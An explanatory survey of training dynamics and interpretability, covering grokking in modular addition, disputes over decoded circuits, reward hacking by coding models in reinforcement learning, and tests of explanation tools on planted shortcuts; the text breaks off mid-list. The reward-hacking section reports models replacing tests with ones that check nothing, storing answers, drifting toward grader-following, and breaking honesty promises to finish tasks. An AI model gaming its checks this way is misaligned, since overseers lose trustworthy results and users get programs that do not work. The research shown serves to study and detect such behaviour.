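For 8,000 epochs in the middle of training, the ordinary training and test losses did not change. The network gave the same correct answers to the training questions, but the way it produced them was changing. The change was an improvement, from a stored table that was useless on new questions to a general procedure. Poor scores on the held-out test throughout the first two phases revealed the memorisation, but not the development of the general procedure. The test score jumped only when the network shed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the procedure it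 had already learned.

Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pushed the network to shed the memorised table. In this experiment it shrank weights by 0.1% per step, so a weight that the gradient had stopped renewing would lose about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps. Once the circular method answers the training questions, the gradient does little to renew the table, so it decays. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked.

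*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains the change by comparing the size of the weights each method needs. A memorised table needs larger weights as it stores more examples, while the general, circular method needs the same size however many examples there are. Above a certain amount of data, the general method therefore needs smaller weights. This is close to the compression account of Marty and colleagues, with the size of the weights in place of bits. Experiments confirmed the paper's prediction that a network that has grokked would lose the general method if it continued training on a much smaller dataset. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) examines another reversal on the same p = 113 task, called "anti-grokking", in which a network that had generalised later stops doing so.

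The progress measures have a serious practical limit. Computing restricted loss at epoch 3,000 requires knowing which five frequencies the network will be using at epoch 14,000. For this one task, researchers can instead compute the excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and take the largest, but they still need to know that the method will involve frequencies. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no general theory that would predict when the jump will come.

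### The clock and the pizza

All five of those networks had the same architecture. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied the architecture, using p = 59. Their Model B was a standard one-layer transformer. In Model A, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so the heads could add the two inputs but not multiply them. Both models reached perfect accuracy.

Zhong's team call the angle-identity method the Clock. Step 2 of the Clock requires multiplication, which Model A's attention cannot do. The team concluded that Model A uses another method, the Pizza, which starts from the same circle but uses the point halfway between the two numbers.

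On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 has coordinates −0.43 and −0.25. It lies in the direction 210°, halfway between 9 at 270° and 5 at 150°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of the answer, 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies at 30°, which also doubles to 60°, and 30° and 210° are opposite ends of one line through the centre. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on this line. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The points closest to each line form two thin slices, which give the method its name.

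A network can do the doubling with nothing more than absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. If the midpoint is (x, y), it computes

α = |x| − |y| and β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

For 9 + 5 these come to 0.18 and 0.35, a point at about 63°. The nearest hour is 2, at 60°. The calculation is approximate but accurate enough to pick the right hour.

The Pizza fails when two numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre. On a clock, 9 and 3 add up to 12, while 10 and 4 add up to 2, but both pairs have the same midpoint, so the midpoint doesn't determine the sum. With an odd p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the closer they come to it, the lower the network's score for the right answer. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When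 Zhong and colleagues cut Model A down to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B reached 100%.

The models also differed on two other measurements. In the Pizza, a small change to either input shifts the midpoint in the same way, so the output should respond similarly to both. The similarity of the two responses was 99% in Model A and 33% in Model B. The Pizza's confidence should also depend on how far apart the two numbers are. A measure that is close to 0 when this distance matters and close to 1 when it does not was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

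The researchers then trained many networks with attention strengths between these two extremes. Networks with weaker attention mostly learned the Pizza, and those with stronger attention mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher attention strength for wider networks. By a strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged their numbers along lines or looping curves and also reached 100% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues left the methods of these other networks for later study.

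D'Amour and colleagues had already shown that networks with equal scores can behave differently on new kinds of input. The Clock and Pizza models can't be told apart this way, because there are only 59 × 59 possible questions and both models answer all of them correctly. Only the confidence of their outputs or an inspection of their internals can distinguish them.

### A dispute over the same weights

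McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed that these are two methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they propose that Clock, Pizza and plain networks without attention all follow one general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of likely candidates, and a handful of frequencies together leave only one. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are different ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

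Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the networks that Zhong's team had released and grouped the neurons by frequency. In the supposed Clock network, the signals entering a group formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

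Both sides accept the circles, the small set of frequencies and the final sum of cosines, and Nanda's deletion tests concern these same parts. They disagree about the middle step, in which the network combines the two numbers. McCracken and colleagues note that the original analysis never fully explained how ReLU neurons come to represent the angle of the sum, so the dispute concerns the weakest part of that analysis. The two sides also disagree about where two networks must match to count as using the same method. Zhong's measurements came largely from outputs and how they respond to small changes, while the reply's analysis uses signals on their way into the neurons.

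The outcome matters a good deal for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar mechanisms. If it is false, researchers would have to decode every new model from scratch.

### The identifiability objection

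Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They find that the usual standards for a decoded mechanism do not single out one explanation of a network. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it, and they use the word in the same sense for explanations.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough to search exhaustively. They looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that reproduce the network's behaviour on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in all.

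One neuron can have two readings. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If any activity above 0.5 counts as "on", the neuron can be described as an OR gate. If the threshold is 1.5, it can be described as an AND gate. The neuron's activity alone does not determine which threshold to use.

The team also searched in reverse, from a candidate algorithm to parts of the network that behave like its intermediate steps, even when someone interferes with those parts. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

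Méloux and colleagues discuss several answers to their own objection. A pragmatic one is that an explanation may not need to be the only one if it correctly predicts what the network will do and how to alter it. Physicists have long used two formulations of mechanics that posit different quantities and make identical predictions. Another answer is to tighten the standards, for instance by requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. A third is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this still left more than one.

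The pragmatic answer is stronger for some purposes than for others. Someone who wants to know whether an X-ray model relies on the type of scanner doesn't need a unique circuit, provided that all the adequate explanations agree on the scanner, but someone who wants to certify the exact procedure does need one. The modular addition network has to satisfy far more constraints than an XOR network with four possible inputs, and Nanda's deletions tested both what the explanation includes and what it omits. This makes a wholly mistaken account much less likely, but competent researchers have still read the middle step of such networks in incompatible ways.

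Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks might also be a special case, although they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a small group of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Two standard ways of disabling a neuron, setting its activity to zero and replacing it with activity from another input, gave completely different results for the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise finds that an analyst can reach different circuits through equally defensible choices, and that these circuits aren't interchangeable in function. This makes it less likely that they are merely different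 descriptions of one mechanism. *Certified Circuits* (2026) partly addresses a related weakness, in which rewording the examples yields a different circuit, by guaranteeing that the circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the set of examples.

### Larger models by 2026

Nobody has decoded a large language model as thoroughly as the modular addition network. The neurons of large models are harder to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. People can interpret many of these features. By mid-2024 this worked on models with billions of parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of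 Inference* (2026) describes more recent work that traces circuits among these features instead of among raw neurons. Researchers have used this approach to trace parts of particular behaviours, including how one language model adds two-digit numbers.

The results depend heavily on the size of the components studied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components are much the same across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task, but vary from example to example. One reason for this variation may be that a model has no single method for a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports signs that models use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task.

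Studies of how a method forms are rarer still. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most circuit research examines one model, often at a single point in its training. Barez and colleagues describe an exception that resembles the modular addition case. Early in training, small language models guess the next word largely from how common words are. Then, over a fairly short period, they form "induction heads", attention heads that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Given "A B C A B", the model now predicts C. The models' ability to use earlier text improves sharply at this point, though the overall loss shows only a small bump. When researchers altered the architecture so that these heads could form more easily, the improvement came earlier, which is better evidence that the heads cause it than the match in timing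 alone.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds grokking beyond the original networks, in an image generator that does modular addition with pictures, again using waves and angle identities. But language models train on far more data and usually see each passage only a few times, and Barez and colleagues report that no study has shown that the numerical findings about grokking carry over to such training. They add that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, as it was in 2023. Researchers first find a mechanism in the finished model and then look for it in saved copies from earlier in the run. Forecasts exist mainly for narrower matters, such as whether a model will memorise a particular passage.

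## Coding models that stop solving the task during reinforcement learning

The network that learned modular addition trained on questions paired with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces attempts, and a program called the grader gives each attempt a number, called the reward. Training then makes the kinds of attempts that earned a high reward more likely. Programming exercises suit this method well because the grader can test a program written by a language model by running it on inputs with known outputs. The model earns the reward if its program passes these tests.

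Engineers want a program that works on every valid input, but the tests cover only some inputs. A program can pass by returning stored answers for the tested inputs. If the model can edit the test code, it can also make the tests pass regardless of what the program does. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. This kind of shortcut can spread quickly because the model trains on its own attempts.

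### How one exploit spreads

Several of the studies below use the same training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

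*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) and *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) both give a program a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing. If all 16 attempts at a hard problem compile and only one passes, by an exploit, the mean reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the exploit an advantage of 3.87 and every other attempt an advantage of −0.26. When all attempts compile and a share q of them passes, each passing attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). If eight of the other attempts were honest solutions, q would be 9/16 and the exploit's advantage would drop to 0.88, the same as each honest solution's.

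An exploit therefore increases reward most on problems that the model can rarely solve. The model also has to produce the exploit by chance at least once, because training can't reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

### When solving and passing come apart

In most programming tasks, it takes a lot of work to find out whether a program that passes its tests really solves the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where this takes almost none. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, with 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, 3 × 5 + 7 works. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can change both. The proxy reward, which is used in training, is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which is never used in training, is 1 if the expression solves the original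 problem. The researchers could log both and count an attempt as cheating when the proxy reward was 1 and the true reward was 0.

They first trained eight small open models this way. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. Models therefore don't always learn to exploit a flawed test, at least at this size and over a few hundred training steps.

The result changed when the models first learned from another model's solutions, a common way of preparing for reinforcement learning. Khalifa's team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept the 15,599 that passed the same exploitable test, including successful cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples. During reinforcement learning, several models that had not cheated before began to cheat within 100 steps,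 and two of them ended with cheating rates above 96%. Llama 3.1 8B had the same preparation but hardly cheated, so the examples were not enough on their own to cause cheating.

The researchers tested whether the proportion of cheating solutions mattered, and not just the amount of data, by keeping the dataset at 2,000 solutions and replacing honest ones with cheating ones. Models trained on 10% or 20% cheating solutions began cheating earlier than models trained on 5%. The examples also seem to have affected which exploit a model used. A model that had learned from o4-mini's solutions tampered with the test, while one that discovered cheating without examples changed the problem into one it could solve.

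Some models began cheating after their true reward had stopped rising, while others had been producing correct solutions and switched to cheating. The modular addition network, by contrast, built a general method while its scores stayed flat and then dropped the memorised answers. In the coding models, the exploit replaced the better method while the training reward kept rising, so an engineer who watched only that reward would have thought the run was successful.

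### Failed exploits, then a working one

Wu and Tang followed the change more closely in two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The models worked on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. They could replace the test code, though they were not instructed to. In five runs of each model, each from a different random seed, the attempts went through the same three phases.

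1. For roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts replaced the tests, but mostly with new tests that the model's own program then failed. They earned little.
2. Until about step 25, the models made fewer such attempts and mostly tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded.
3. After that, test replacement returned, now with tests that checked nothing. These attempts earned the full reward and soon made up most of the output.

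Somebody who inspected one of these models at step 20 would have seen its rate of exploits falling. That can mean that training is removing the behaviour, or only that the current version of it doesn't work.

Wu and Tang suspected that the exploits came back because honest solutions earned so little reward in the second phase. They first replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never entered the third phase, but Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still returned to exploits. They then limited how many correct solutions could affect each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to exploits. This is strong evidence that scarce reward played a role, because the problems stayed the same and only the reward for solving them changed. It also fits the advantage formula, in which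 honest successes in a group reduce the advantage an exploit receives.

Their explanation of why the second wave of exploits worked is less well supported. They suggest that the honest phase taught the models more about what a passing answer looks like. But chance may be enough to explain it, if a few attempts happened to contain tests that checked nothing. With nearly every other attempt in the group failing, such an attempt would get a very large advantage, whatever the model had learned during the honest phase.

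The exploits could also be detected from the models' internal activity. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone takes an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the resulting differences in the model's activity to get a direction. They scored each programming attempt by how far its activity lay in that direction. A randomly chosen exploit outscored a randomly chosen non-exploit attempt 97% of the time. Control directions, such as one for wordiness, managed only 51% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Reducing the reward of high-scoring attempts during training suppressed exploits more reliably than removing the direction from the model's activity while it wrote.

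However, Deng and colleagues note that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to disguise it. Wu and Tang acknowledge that they built their setting to make exploits visible, and that removing the model's write access to the tests is generally the simpler remedy.

### Predicting when exploits take over

SimHack assumes that some loopholes will remain and tries to predict when a model will come to exploit them in a planned training run. Deng and colleagues logged 325 training runs, with more than 19.3 million attempts at LeetCode problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 recipes, each of which fixes the starting model, the problems and their order, the number of attempts per problem, and settings such as the learning rate. Each environment contained one of two built-in loopholes: the model could supply its own tests, or it could tailor its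 program to examples shown in the problem. The researchers defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploit the loophole.

How often a model used the exploit before training turned out to be a poor guide. Some models with a higher initial rate took longer to reach the onset. The simulator therefore follows the run itself, in miniature. For each problem it stores three probabilities, those of a correct solution, an exploit and anything else, and then repeats a short cycle:

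1. Pick the problems that the recipe schedules for this step.
2. Draw the recipe's number of attempts for each problem at random from the stored probabilities.
3. Compute advantages and update the probabilities for every problem, including the ones not drawn.

One part of the update strengthens or weakens the model's existing tendencies on a problem, and the other carries the effect of one problem over to others. The team estimated both parts from a few real runs. Computing the update takes far less compute than training a language model because it doesn't involve the model's billions of parameters.

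In the main test, the team fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted eight unseen recipes for the larger model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the recipes. For comparison, predicting the onset of some runs from five other real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator did better partly because it could average over 100 simulated runs, while real onsets under one recipe vary widely by chance. A single run is therefore weak evidence about what a training procedure will produce, as it was for the image classifiers that differed only in their random seed.

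Exploitation began earlier in training when models made more attempts per problem. If a model uses an exploit once in 500 attempts, for example, a group of 16 attempts has about a 3% chance of including the exploit, and a group of 64 has about a 12% chance, so the exploit turns up sooner.

The exploit also began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. This is consistent with Phi-4-mini, which kept solving the task on easier problems, because here the total difficulty stays the same and only its timing changes. Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy start leaves the hard problems for later, when correct solutions are rare and so compete little with an exploit.

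The team then used the simulator to choose four promising orders from a hand-designed set. In real runs, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy without exploits, measured before the onset, was a relative 4.7% higher. The standard orders included one that put easy problems first and one that put the most exploit-prone problems early, so the delay compared with a random order alone could be smaller. A later onset also helps only if an engineer stops the run in time.

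With the visible examples, the most common suspicious programs at the start were ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the examples. Programs with stored answers were much rarer at first but came to dominate. Ranking problems by how often suspicious programs appeared would therefore have singled out the wrong problems. The simulator instead ranks them by how strongly an exploit on one problem raises the rate of exploits on others.

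All these figures depend on a detector whose rules cover only known exploits. For the loophole in which the model supplies its own tests, the rules compare those tests with the full set and with a reference solution, and they flag even a correct program if its tests are too lenient. But a program that got past the full tests in an unforeseen way would count as correct. SimHack therefore predicts the onset of exploits that the researchers already understood, in environments where they had left the loophole open. In a large company's training environments, the exploits that matter most may be ones nobody has written a rule for.

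### Following the grader or the user

A detector that classifies attempts cannot distinguish two models that make identical attempts for different reasons. One model might write good programs because users want them and another because the grader rewards them, and their output would look the same as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) aims to distinguish such models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that a model has absorbed and that affects what it does, with no claim about inner experience.

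The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and style guides that treated a false claim about what the grader rewards as an established fact. The documents never showed a model acting on the claim, because the model could then have simply copied the behaviour. The researchers avoided the more obvious test, which is to state the claim in the model's instructions. The claims had to be false and were often implausible, so a capable model might disregard them. It might also recognise a test and give the answer the testers seemed to want.

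For the first experiments, Højmark and colleagues chose matters of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to put single or double quotation marks around text. If the documents say only that the grader rewards double quotes, and the model starts using them, it might be following the grader, or it might have inferred that users like double quotes too. The researchers call this inference belief transfer, and they observed it in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a certain style, the model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Tests with a single authority gave about the same result whichever authority the documents described.

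The solution was to put the authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes, and another copy learns the reverse. The measurement is the difference

R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double),

where R is the rate of double quotes. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader, a negative one that it follows users. A general liking for double quotes raises both rates and cancels out. To check the method, the team applied it to three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, it identified the right authority for each version.

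The researchers then tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from one long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later copies followed the grader over users and leadership more than earlier copies did, though the size of the trend varied by evaluation. Later copies might have become more responsive to documents of every kind, so as a control they also used documents that set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership. How much the copies favored one of these authorities over the other changed comparatively little.

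In one evaluation, which involved more than style, the model promises a supervisor to be honest, then finds that it can complete the task only by breaking the promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completing the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke the promise.

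| | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 40% | 24% |
| Later copy | 87% | 9% |

Switching from one set of documents to the other roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise in the earlier copy and multiplies them by nearly 70 in the later copy. The 87% is close to the later copy's rate before it had read any documents, so the documents hardly taught it to break promises. They did show that it would mostly keep its promises if it had learned that the grader rewarded this. Both sets of documents lowered the earlier copy's rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. That effect could raise or lower both rates in a row of the table, but it doesn't explain why the gap between them grew from 16 points in the earlier copy to 78 in the later one.

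Reward hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards that preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 results extend the evidence beyond small models, but they come from a single training run and don't show how the released o3, which also had safety training, would behave. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one authority. In some environments, the models seldom recalled what they had read.

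In the first attempt to repeat the finding in another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency, or the invented documents may have worked less well on it. So far, the increase over training has been found only in o3.

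### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe mathematically how such tendencies spread. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They verified it in experiments with different training set-ups and models.

An online essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose that a model reasons about the grader in a share p of its attempts, and that these earn an average reward s. The other attempts use ordinary methods particular to each environment and earn h. The average reward is then

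ps + (1 − p)h.

If p = σ(z), where σ is the function used in the two-input model of shortcut learning, gradient training changes z at the rate p(1 − p)(s − h). Reasoning about the grader therefore becomes more common when it earns more than the ordinary methods (s > h), but slowly while it is rare. Practice raises h at a rate proportional to 1 − p, since only attempts that use the ordinary methods improve them. The outcome depends on whether h reaches s before reasoning about the grader has spread.

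In an example with invented values, p starts at 1%, s stays at 0.8 and h starts at 0.2. With one environment and a step size of 1, the ordinary method catches up after about 13 steps, and p never gets much above 1%. A second case divides the same amount of training among 100 environments and assumes that reasoning about the grader carries over fully between them, while the ordinary methods don't carry over at all. Each ordinary method then gets a hundredth of the practice, but reward-seeking gets as much as before. After about 190 steps, reward-seeking accounts for half of all attempts, compared with 0.8% after the same number of steps in a single environment.

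With these values, there must be at least 27 environments for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts before the ordinary methods catch up. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the minimum rises to about 257 environments. Simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

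The simple model's result depends mostly on its assumption about what carries over between environments. Honest skills such as arithmetic or careful debugging also carry over, and to the extent that they do, h rises in every environment at once and reward-seeking has less of an advantage. The simple model also sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and treats the two skills as separate, although a coding model that reasons about its grader still has to write the program. The equations don't give the values of s, h and the carry-over for a large model, so researchers have to measure them in real training runs.

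The usual remedy is to fix the grader. In the equations, closing a loophole lowers s, and giving the model problems it can solve raises h, which is what kept Phi-4-mini solving the task. But if the grader rewards exactly what users want, and a model that reasons about the grader does as well as one that doesn't, then s equals h and the rate of change is zero. Training then stops favouring reward-seeking, but it doesn't remove any that the model has already acquired.

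## Do explanation tools find a shortcut that was planted?

Fixing the grader affects future training, but an engineer with a finished model still needs to know which method it learned. Many engineers use explanation tools, which are programs that estimate what a trained model's output depends on. For a chest X-ray model, such a tool might produce a heat map with the most important pixels in red. It's hard to check whether the heat map is right, even if it looks reassuring because it centres on the lung, since nobody knows the model's method independently.

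Researchers get round this by planting a shortcut. They

1. add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class and train a model on them;
2. confirm that the model relies on the cue, for example by adding the tag to new images and counting how many predictions change;
3. apply the tool to this model and to a comparison model that ignores the cue.

A good tool should reveal the cue in the model that uses it and not flag the other model. Researchers have to confirm that the first model does use the cue, because a model may ignore a cue in its training data.

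### How the main tools work

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The simplest score for a pixel xⱼ is the gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the output f changes when the pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline b, often an all-black picture, and gives pixel j the score

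(xⱼ − bⱼ) × (average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the straight line from b to x).

SHAP, another popular method, replaces various combinations of features with values from other examples and averages how much restoring feature j changes the output.

These scores can disagree without any of them being wrong. After 100 training steps, the two-input model of shortcut learning has a weight of about 3.55 on the core feature and 1.75 on the shortcut. The gradient equals the weights, so it ranks the core feature first. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives each feature's contribution to the output. It ranks the shortcut first, because the shortcut contributes 1.75 and the core feature, which is only 0.2 in size, contributes 0.71.

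Concept tests explain a model's output in terms of ideas such as "stripes" instead of pixels. In TCAV, the best known, a researcher collects images with and without the concept and finds the direction in the model's internal activity that separates the two sets. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small move in that direction would raise the model's score for the class. The researcher has to choose the concept in advance.

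Influence functions rank training examples by estimating how the model's loss on a test image would change if training had given each example slightly more weight. If nearly all the top-ranked examples for a tagged X-ray also carry the tag, the model may be using the tag.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a shortcut in a training set of animal pictures by placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

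The team compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that puts all the weight on the background, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods averaged between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient ideal, but the team built that ideal partly from each method's own map of the background. Most of the methods highlighted the background, at least for researchers who knew that it was the shortcut.

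The attribution maps were less useful to other people. The team asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With Gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one with a background shortcut. With Integrated Gradients maps, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's maps did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended it.

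They rejected other faulty models more firmly, such as one trained on wrong labels, but mostly because those models predicted the wrong breeds. Judging a model by its predictions doesn't help detect a shortcut that still produces the right breed. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

Some methods had a more basic fault. Their maps can look sharp but reflect little of what the network's upper layers learned. When the researchers reset those layers to random values, the maps from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, hardly changed. Several related methods had the same problem.

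### A cue that nobody suspects

An engineer who receives a model from someone else may not know which cue to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this case with three cues, planting each in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog pictures. Two cues were visible, a hospital tag and vertical stripes. The third, a slight background blur, was hard to see.

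To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only images without it, where no map can highlight it. On such images, Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps from models that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 to maps from normal models. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But the engineer has no normal model for comparison, and would have no reason to suspect a hospital tag from an odd-looking map of a hand. The researchers'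 conclusion that the maps give no warning therefore still holds in practice.

When the image does contain the tag, the problem is false alarms. The researchers measured these by how closely each method's map matched an ideal map with all the weight on the tag. The table shows this similarity, not a percentage of cases.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
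|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog pictures, the map highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model did not use it as when it did. With the plain gradient, the match was even better for the model that did not use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the attribution methods reliably showed reliance on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

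TCAV did better on false alarms. When the researchers tested for the cues themselves, it revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores of normal and cue-reliant models did not differ significantly. With influence functions, the share of top-ranked training images that contained the cue rose for all three cues, but only when the researchers started from a test image that contained the cue.

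A second user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. Some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on a spurious cue. These are the median ratings, on the same five-point scale, for the model that did rely on one.

| Shown alongside the predictions | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
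| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the model, and the same combination earned a normal model just 3.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise using these tools to confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a visible cue, on images that contain the cue. But anyone who can do this could often add the cue to other images and see whether the predictions change, which is how the researchers determined whether their models used it.

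### Why a score may not settle the question

Attribution scores also have a limit that no improvement in the heat maps would remove. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove it for methods with two properties, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP both have:

- **Completeness.** The scores of all features add up to the output on this input minus the average output on the baseline.
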